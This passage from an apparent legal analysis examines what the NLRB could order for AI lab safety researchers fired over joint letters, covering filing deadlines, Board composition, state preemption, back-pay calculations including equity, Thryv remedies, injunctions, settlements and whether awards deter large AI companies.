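Balesni later said that part of him wished the firing was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If that were the explanation, OpenAI would win under *Wright Line*, because a careless mistake isn't retaliation. It could still lose under *Burnup & Sims*, but only if the supposed leak was part of protected group action, and contact with an auditor on the company's behalf probably wasn't.

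### The letter after the firing

On October 8, the three published a joint letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to Mowshowitz, they made requests about outside auditors and monitoring, and also asked OpenAI to spell out what contact staff may have with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess the limits. The letter is more clearly protected than most of what they had done before, because this last request is for a clear workplace rule on something employees fear could get them fired.

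The letter came after the firing, so it would help the three researchers only if OpenAI retaliated for it in some new way, such as by withholding stock or giving a bad reference. The letter also matters to current employees. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. If some of them circulated the letter to ask for clearer rules and a manager threatened them for it, they would have a much simpler case than the three researchers do, with its own six-month deadline.

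### The researchers' deadline

No NLRB charge over the firings appears to be public as of December 2026, but the researchers still have time to file one. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to October 1, which would make the deadline April 1, 2027.

Relying on that date would be unwise. CBS News reported the departures by 2:04 p.m. Eastern time on October 1, about 11 a.m. in San Francisco. If the 2 p.m. meetings took place in California, they must have been on September 30 or earlier. The demand to see the researchers' phones came about a week before the meetings. It could be a separate violation if the officers were looking into protected activity, and the deadline for a charge over it falls around the third week of March. Filing by the middle of March would be safer for both claims.

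### The Board that would hear the case

A charge filed now would go to an agency that has only recently started working normally again. In early 2025, President Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the Board, and Jennifer Abruzzo, the General Counsel, according to Perkins Coie. Wilcox's removal left the Board without the three members it needs to decide cases. Regional offices kept investigating and judges kept holding trials, but for most of the year the Board could not rule on appeals.

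The Board regained its quorum on January 7, 2026, when Murphy and Scott Mayer took office. In its first published decision afterward, it said that regional directors may keep using their delegated powers if it loses its quorum again, according to Mondaq (2026). The Senate confirmed James Macy in August, which gave the Republicans their 3–1 majority. The fifth seat is vacant. Murphy's term ends in December 2027, Mayer's in December 2029, Macy's in August 2030 and Prouty's in August 2031, according to Legal 500.

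Those dates matter because cases are slow. If a charge filed in early 2027 moved at the pace of the Civic Influencers case, the trial would be in the second half of 2028, and the Board might not rule until after the next President takes office in January 2029. Carey's views on protest are therefore a more certain guide to the final result than the present majority's, since she decides whether there is a case at all.

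Carey has made speed her priority. In her August memo, GC 26-04, she wrote that staff had finished investigating 9,247 of the cases that were pending when she arrived in January, and had cut the number awaiting a decision by more than half. That implies an initial backlog of somewhat under 18,500 cases. The faster pace is good for people who want a quick answer, but not necessarily for those who want a complaint issued, because the figure doesn't show how many of the finished cases were dismissed.

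The same memo contains her list of precedents for the Board to reconsider, which also includes *Thryv*, a decision on compensation. Regional offices still apply those precedents for now, and she chose not to issue the usual memo requiring them to send whole categories of cases to Washington. In theory, a regional director could therefore issue a complaint over an AI warning without asking headquarters, though few would do so on a question this new.

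### The President's power and employers' lawsuits

The Act allows the President to remove a Board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In December 2025, the D.C. Circuit held that this limit is unconstitutional and that Wilcox's removal was valid. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, raised the wider question of whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that allowed such limits. The justices had heard argument but had not ruled when Mondaq reviewed the Board's position in April 2026.

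Board members therefore know that a President can fire them over a decision he dislikes. Leading AI companies have close and changeable relations with the White House, so the threat of firing might help or hurt any of these companies.

Employers have used the same constitutional argument to stop cases before trial. In August 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld orders that halted NLRB proceedings against SpaceX and two other companies, because it thought the job protections of Board members and administrative law judges were probably unconstitutional. The Third Circuit disagreed that December, holding that an old statute restricting injunctions in labor disputes prevents courts from blocking the Board this way. If the President can freely remove Board members, employers can no longer object to the members' job protections, but they can still object to the judges'. An AI company with enough of a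 presence in Texas to sue there could try to stop a case this way, and even an unsuccessful suit can delay a trial by months.

### California's attempt to fill the gap

Most American AI labs are in California, which tried to give workers an alternative to the NLRB. Governor Newsom signed AB 288 in September 2025, while the NLRB had no quorum. The law would have let private-sector workers take their cases to the state's Public Employment Relations Board, which normally handles government employees' cases, if the NLRB had effectively given up its role, for example through long delays.

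The NLRB sued, and on December 26, 2025, six days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked the state from applying it to workers the NLRA covers. The obstacle is a 1959 Supreme Court decision, *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, which generally prevents states from regulating conduct that the NLRA protects or forbids. A federal court in New York had blocked a similar state law in November 2025.

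*Garmon* applies even when the NLRB does nothing. If Carey's office refuses to prosecute a charge over an AI warning, the researchers can't ask a California agency to enforce their Section 7 rights instead. *Garmon* can also affect lawsuits under other state laws, because an employer may argue that a claim is about group action and belongs before the NLRB. A researcher who sues under a whistleblower statute would be safer basing her claim on what she disclosed, and to whom, than on her colleagues signing the letter with her.

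## What the Board can order for a fired worker

A researcher who wins her case can get her job back and much of the pay she lost. She can't get damages for distress or harm to her reputation, and the company doesn't pay a fine. A Board order is meant to put her roughly where she would have been if the company hadn't fired her.

### What an order contains

Under Section 10(c), in the U.S. Code, the Board must tell an employer that broke the law to "cease and desist", and to take whatever "affirmative action" will serve the Act's policies, "including reinstatement of employees with or without back pay". For an employee fired over a joint letter, the company would normally have to:

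1. stop firing or threatening people for acting together
2. offer her the old job, or a substantially equivalent one if it no longer exists, with her seniority and other rights intact
3. pay what she lost, with interest
4. remove the firing from her file
5. post a notice for 60 days that describes the order and employees' Section 7 rights in plain language

If a posted notice wouldn't reach the affected employees, the company has to mail it to them at its own expense, according to an OnLabor guide to remedies.

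The Board can protect the researchers' right to keep asking for the changes they sought in their letter, such as a delay to a model or a policy against retaliation, but it can't make the company agree to them.

The Act bars the Board from ordering reinstatement or back pay for anyone fired "for cause", and this can matter even after an employee has proved that her firing was illegal. If the company later discovers serious misconduct for which it would have fired anyone, the Board normally doesn't order reinstatement and ends her back pay on the day of the discovery. A researcher who copied confidential test results as she left could lose most of her award.

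### Why the Board can't fine a company

The limit on punishment comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Republic Steel Corp. v. Labor Board* (1940). The Board had ordered a steel company to rehire workers with back pay. Some of them had meanwhile earned money on government work-relief projects. The Board subtracted those earnings from the back pay, as was normal, but then ordered the company to pay the same amount to the government.

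Chief Justice Hughes called the Act "essentially remedial" and struck out the payments to the government as penalties. He reasoned that the Board's role was to compensate employees, not the public. He added that deterring other violations was not enough to justify an order, because that argument would let the Board set up any system of penalties it liked. Justices Black and Douglas disagreed because they thought an employer that expected to owe full back pay, whatever the workers had earned on relief projects, would be more likely to obey the Act.

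Suppose a lab fires six researchers and everyone else on its safety teams stops raising concerns. The Board can order the lab to rehire the six and tell the rest of the staff about their rights. It can't increase the award to account for the fear the firings caused or the public's loss of a warning it needed.

### The duty to look for another job

The Board reduces a fired employee's back pay by what she earns elsewhere, and may also reduce it by what she should have earned. This rule comes from *Phelps Dodge Corp. v. NLRB* (1941), in which a copper mining company refused to hire some men after a strike because of their union ties. The Board ordered the company to pay their lost wages, minus what they had actually earned. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board should also consider deducting losses that a worker "willfully incurred", for example by a "clearly unjustifiable refusal to take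 desirable new employment".

An employee therefore has to make a reasonable effort to find work, and should keep records of the search. According to the NLRB's *Acting General Counsel to provide more effective backpay remedies*, two 2007 Board decisions required fired employees to start looking within two weeks and required the General Counsel to prove that they had searched diligently. The acting General Counsel at the time of that announcement wanted the Board to reconsider both decisions, but the Board does not appear to have overruled them.

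This duty could be awkward for people who left a lab because of their fears about AI. If a rival lab offered a fired safety researcher an equivalent job and she declined because she considered that lab reckless too, her old employer would argue that she chose to lose the money. She could answer that her refusal was reasonable for someone in her profession, but there seems to be no precedent about AI researchers. Taking a nonprofit job at a third of the pay would raise a similar dispute, though her case would be stronger if she had first looked for comparable work.

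Frankfurter also held that the Board may order reinstatement even for someone who has already found an equally good job. He pointed out that otherwise a company could fire the leaders of an organizing effort, wait for them to find work elsewhere, and never have to take them back. That could easily happen at an AI company, whose most outspoken researchers may have other offers within days.

### A researcher's back pay

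The Board calculates back pay separately for each quarter of the year. Its regulations, reprinted by J. J. Keller (2025), require the calculation to show what the employee would have earned in each quarter, what she earned elsewhere and what expenses she had. According to the NLRB Office of Inspector General, these are the expenses of looking for and holding a new job, and the Board subtracts them from her outside earnings before it deducts those earnings from her back pay.

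Suppose a researcher earns $350,000 a year in salary and receives another $450,000 a year in vesting equity, meaning stock that becomes hers as she continues to work. Her lab fires her over a letter that the Act protects. She is out of work for six months and then takes a job worth $500,000 a year. The Board orders reinstatement and back pay three years after the firing. If the Board counts all the equity at its original value, the calculation looks like this:

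| Period | Quarters | Old job, per quarter | New job, per quarter | Loss per quarter | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work | 2 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| In the new job | 10 | $200,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| Three years | 12 | | | | $1,150,000 |

Interest compounds daily, according to the NLRB's *Compliance Manual*. At an annual rate of 7%, it would add roughly $140,000. The manual also provides for job-search costs and for the extra tax people can owe when they receive several years' pay at once. But a researcher who already pays close to the top rate wouldn't owe much extra.

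Counting by quarters usually helps employees whose earnings are uneven. If the new employer paid her a $300,000 signing bonus in her first quarter, and the Board assigned all of it to that quarter, she would have no loss for that quarter and her award would fall by $75,000. If the Board instead compared her total earnings over the three years, her award would fall by $300,000.

The example assumes that her old pay would have stayed the same. The *Compliance Manual* lets the agency estimate her lost pay from her own past earnings or from what comparable colleagues or her replacement earned. If pay at the lab has doubled since the firing, she would want the agency to use her colleagues' earnings. But the company could argue that she wouldn't have stayed for the whole period. If it closed her team a year after the firing for reasons unrelated to the letter, and laid off everyone on it, her back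 pay would probably end then.

Back pay accumulates until the company makes a valid offer of reinstatement, so two more years of appeals would cost the lab in the example another $600,000 before interest. The company can limit its losses by offering the job back early, since back pay stops even if the worker turns the offer down.

The Board often settles the amount of back pay in a separate proceeding after it has ruled that the firing was illegal. In one such proceeding, according to a federal appeals court, an agency examiner testified that a company called Lou's owed a fired worker, Hershey, $49,817. By then the agency had amended its figures four times. Calculating back pay for someone with private-company stock would be considerably harder.

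### Equity and later gains in its value

More than half of the researcher's pay is equity, so whether back pay includes it could affect the total more than anything else in the calculation. Back pay covers "earnings and other compensation", according to the Inspector General, and the agency's manual has separate headings for retirement benefits, insurance and "other forms of compensation". Equity that an employee earns by working is easily described as compensation, but the Board does not appear to have published a decision on how to value unvested stock in a private technology company.

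If the Board ignored the equity, it would count only $87,500 in lost pay for each quarter the researcher was out of work. If her new job paid the whole $500,000 in cash, the Board would count no further loss, and her award would fall from $1,150,000 to $175,000.

If equity counts, the next problem is which date to use to value it. Her stock might be worth $450,000 a year when the lab grants it, considerably more when each part vests, and several times as much when the Board rules. In the example, three years of equity comes to $1,350,000 at its value when granted, but it would be worth $4,050,000 if the lab's value tripled by the date of the order. The $2,700,000 difference is more than twice the entire award.

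The researcher could argue that the Board has to restore what she would have had if she had not been fired, including the stock. On that view, the simplest remedy is to give her the shares themselves. This fits the usual order to restore an employee's rights along with her job, and it would avoid having to guess a price.

The company could answer that back pay replaces lost pay, and that any gain in her shares after they vest is an investor's profit. It doesn't owe an ordinary employee the money she might have made by investing her lost salary in the stock market. She might also have sold her shares as soon as she could. The Board could reasonably look at whether the company let staff sell, and whether colleagues in her position usually sold.

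The value at vesting seems the most likely compromise, because that is when the stock would have become hers and when each quarter's loss arises. But the question is still open, and this prediction is too uncertain to plan around.

The Board may also have to decide whether equity from a new employer reduces a fired worker's back pay. Under the agency's manual, medical insurance and retirement contributions from a new job normally don't, as a federal appeals court noted when it rejected a company's attempt to deduct such benefits. A researcher could ask the Board to treat her new stock the same way. The company could reasonably reply that stock worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year is much more like salary than health insurance. It would also seem unfair to include lost stock in her back pay without deducting the stock she received at her new job.

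### A team head fired over the same letter

Suppose the researcher's team head also signed the letter, and the lab fired them both. The team head hires people and decides their ratings, which makes him a statutory supervisor. He earned $1,200,000 a year and can't find another job for three years, so he loses $3,600,000 in pay.

The Board would award the supervisor nothing. Section 10(c) lets it order a remedy only for an unfair labor practice, and firing a supervisor for joining a protest generally isn't one. It doesn't matter that the letter was accurate, that the company admitted its motive, or that the researcher who protested with him won $1,150,000 and her job back.

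For a technical lead whose status is unclear, the dispute over who assigns the team's work could therefore be worth more than a million dollars.

### Other financial losses under *Thryv*

Fired workers can lose more than their pay. They may miss a mortgage payment, owe a penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early, or have to pay for their own medical care. In *Thryv* (December 2022), the Board said that its orders should compensate employees for all "direct or foreseeable" financial harm, according to the NLRB's *Board Rules Remedies Must Compensate Employees*. The decision doesn't cover distress because it is limited to financial losses.

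For AI staff, such losses might include the cost of moving for a new job, or legal fees for someone whose visa depended on the old one. Companies commonly give departing employees only a short time to buy the shares covered by their stock options. A fired engineer who can't raise the money in time might lose options worth far more than her salary. She could also use *Thryv* to claim later gains in the value of her equity, since a rise in the stock of a fast-growing AI company is foreseeable. The company would say these gains are too speculative.

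Most federal appeals courts that have reached the question have rejected *Thryv*. The Third, Fifth and Sixth Circuits ruled against the Board and the Ninth Circuit ruled for it, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Two-Member Majority Indicates It Won’t Overturn Precedent Absent Third Vote* (2026). The Sixth Circuit's November 2025 decision was split, Labor Relations Update's *Rejected Again* (2025) reports.

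The disagreement is partly about the difference between restoring what an employee lost and awarding damages. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits read the Act as limiting the Board to equitable remedies such as back pay, according to the National Law Review. Employers also argue that the Constitution entitles them to a jury if they have to pay damages. The Ninth Circuit thought the Board could order payments that restore the situation that existed before the employer broke the law, according to The Daily Record's *Supreme Court rejects Macy’s challenge over compensating fired strikers* (2026).

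The Ninth Circuit's case was about Macy's, a department store chain that had locked out union workers. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal, which doesn't mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Top US Court Turns Aside Macy’s Case on Expanded NLRB Remedies* (2026) describes that ruling as the only appeals court endorsement of *Thryv*. The union's lawyers had pointed out that nobody in the case had yet received any *Thryv* relief, which would have made it a poor case for deciding the issue (Anand, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Brief in Opposition*). On October 5, the Court also turned away an appeal from a Third Circuit ruling that involved the Board's heightened remedies (Campbell, 2026, *Justices Turn Away Case Over NLRB Remedies And Review*).

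A D.C. Circuit case is closer to the situation of AI staff. Vermont Information Processing, a software company, fired four engineers over a spreadsheet of salaries. On May 26, 2026, the court upheld the Board's ruling for Christopher Bendel, who had created the spreadsheet, and sent the other three engineers' cases back, according to HRD's *D.C. Circuit partly backs NLRB in software firm's salary spreadsheet case* (2026). The court did not decide whether *Thryv* was lawful, because the company had never raised that objection before the Board, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Punts on NLRB Power to Remedy Labor Law Violations* (2026). Section 10(e) of the Act normally prevents courts from considering arguments that a party did not raise before the Board. *Software Co. Urges Justices To Pause Thryv Order* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company asked the Supreme Court in September to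 pause the order. No ruling on that request appears to be public.

An AI company is unlikely to make the same mistake, since law firms now tell employers to object early. If it does business in Texas, it could also appeal to the Fifth Circuit instead of the Ninth.

*Thryv* is still binding at the Board. In January 2026, when the Board had only two Republican members, they applied it to a volunteer ambulance squad and said they would keep doing so until there were three votes to overrule it. The Board has had three Republican members since August, the month Carey put *Thryv* on her list of precedents to challenge. She noted that its remedies had not yet been tested in a compliance hearing, which settles how much a company owes. Nobody therefore knew, almost four years after the decision, how generously the agency would calculate them.

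Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) points out that overruling a precedent doesn't automatically restore the rule it replaced. The Board might therefore narrow the decision instead of abandoning it. Ordinary back pay would survive either way, because Section 10(c) mentions it explicitly. The researcher in the example could still claim $1,150,000, but might have to pay her own moving costs.

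### Getting the job back before the case ends

Section 10(j) lets the Board ask a federal district court for a temporary order while its own case continues. The court could tell a lab to take the researcher back within months of her firing. Only the Board can make this request, and only after the General Counsel has issued a complaint.

In *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made these orders harder to get. Starbucks had fired seven employees in Memphis who were organizing a union and had let a television crew into their store after hours. About six months later, a district court ordered the company to reinstate them. The court mainly asked whether there was reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, a test the Board could meet with a plausible legal theory.

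The justices held that courts must instead apply the usual four-part test for a preliminary injunction. The Board must show that it is likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favors the order, and that the order is in the public interest.

The first requirement would be a serious obstacle in a case about AI risk. Without a precedent, a judge might think the theory reasonable but not likely to succeed. A worker fired over a letter about a broken safety cabinet would have a much better chance of meeting the requirement than one fired over a letter about human extinction.

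Irreparable harm is also hard to show, because the company can pay lost wages later. The Board would have to show harm that money can't fix, such as colleagues becoming too frightened to sign anything. It could use testimony that a group stopped meeting after the firings. A researcher's loss of access to advanced models, in a field that changes every few months, might also help the case, but the Act mainly protects employees' freedom to act together.

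The General Counsel's office is also selective about seeking 10(j) injunctions. In her February 2026 memo, Carey told regional offices that "not every case is appropriate for 10(j)" and that they should ask an employer about such an order only when the employee's evidence suggests a need for it. The courts may tighten the rules too. Law360's *6th Circ. Won't Rethink NLRB Injunction Standard Shift* reports that in July the Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider a decision that made it harder for the agency to get injunctions forcing employers to bargain. An order to rehire someone is a different kind of injunction, but a fired AI researcher will probably still have to wait for the ordinary process.

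### Settlements under the present General Counsel

Back pay comes more often from a negotiated agreement than from a Board order, according to the Inspector General. Carey's instruction to approve any lawful settlement will probably make negotiated back pay even more common.

Her memo also says regional offices should reserve "enhanced remedies" for "egregious and recidivist situations". These remedies include apology letters, nationwide notices, and meetings where someone reads the notice aloud to staff. An AI company that had never lost an NLRB case could probably settle without its chief executive having to read the notice at an all-hands meeting. Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026) says employers can be "aggressive" both in seeking settlements and in negotiating the terms.

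Board orders normally don't include front pay, which is money for future earnings in place of a return to work, but settlements can. *Inclusion of Front Pay in Board Settlements* (Solomon, 2013) allowed the agency to put front pay in its own settlement agreements. Previously, the parties had to arrange it in a separate letter.

A year after the firing, the researcher in the example has lost $550,000. The lab might offer her $900,000 if she gives up her right to return. That could be a sensible deal for someone who already has another job and faces at least two more years of litigation. It would also let the lab remove a critic permanently and avoid a ruling on the letter.

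Carey has asked the Board to overturn *Metro Health*, its 2024 decision to stop judges from approving "consent orders". These orders gave employers another way to end cases, because a judge could accept the employer's terms even if the employee and the agency's lawyers both objected. If the Board brings them back, a fired researcher who wants a public ruling might not be able to insist on one.

### Whether these sums deter an AI company

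For a lab worth $500 billion, an award of $1,150,000 is proportionally the same as 23 cents for a person with $100,000. Six such awards would total $6,900,000, less than nine years of one researcher's pay.

Even after paying the award, the lab can spend less than if it had kept the researcher. It would have paid her $2,400,000 over the three years. Instead it pays her $1,150,000 plus interest, and keeps most of the difference unless it hires a replacement. It lost three years of her work, though it may have wanted her gone.

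The Board deducts a fired worker's new earnings from her back pay, so firing someone costs a company least when she can easily find another job. If the researcher had found a job with equal pay after one month, her back pay would be about $67,000. The people whose warnings would be most influential, such as well-known scientists with several job offers, are therefore among the cheapest to fire illegally.

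Comparing an award with a company's total value somewhat exaggerates the problem. Managers don't base firing decisions on the company's valuation, and a human resources department may try hard to avoid a million-dollar mistake. But silencing a critic can also be worth a lot to the company. If a researcher's public letter might delay a product that brings in billions of dollars a year, firing her would make financial sense even if the lab was certain to lose the case.

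Other consequences of a firing probably matter more to a lab than the Board's orders. A trial can bring out embarrassing testimony and documents, as Google risked before it settled in 2022. Labs compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom would refuse to join a company that had fired people for a safety letter. Bad publicity can also push a company to change faster than any agency can, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements.

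The Act gives a rich company much more reason to avoid a second round of illegal firings than to avoid the first. When a federal appeals court enforces a Board order to stop retaliating, it becomes a court order. If the company then fires another group for a protected letter, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it, which the Board cannot do.
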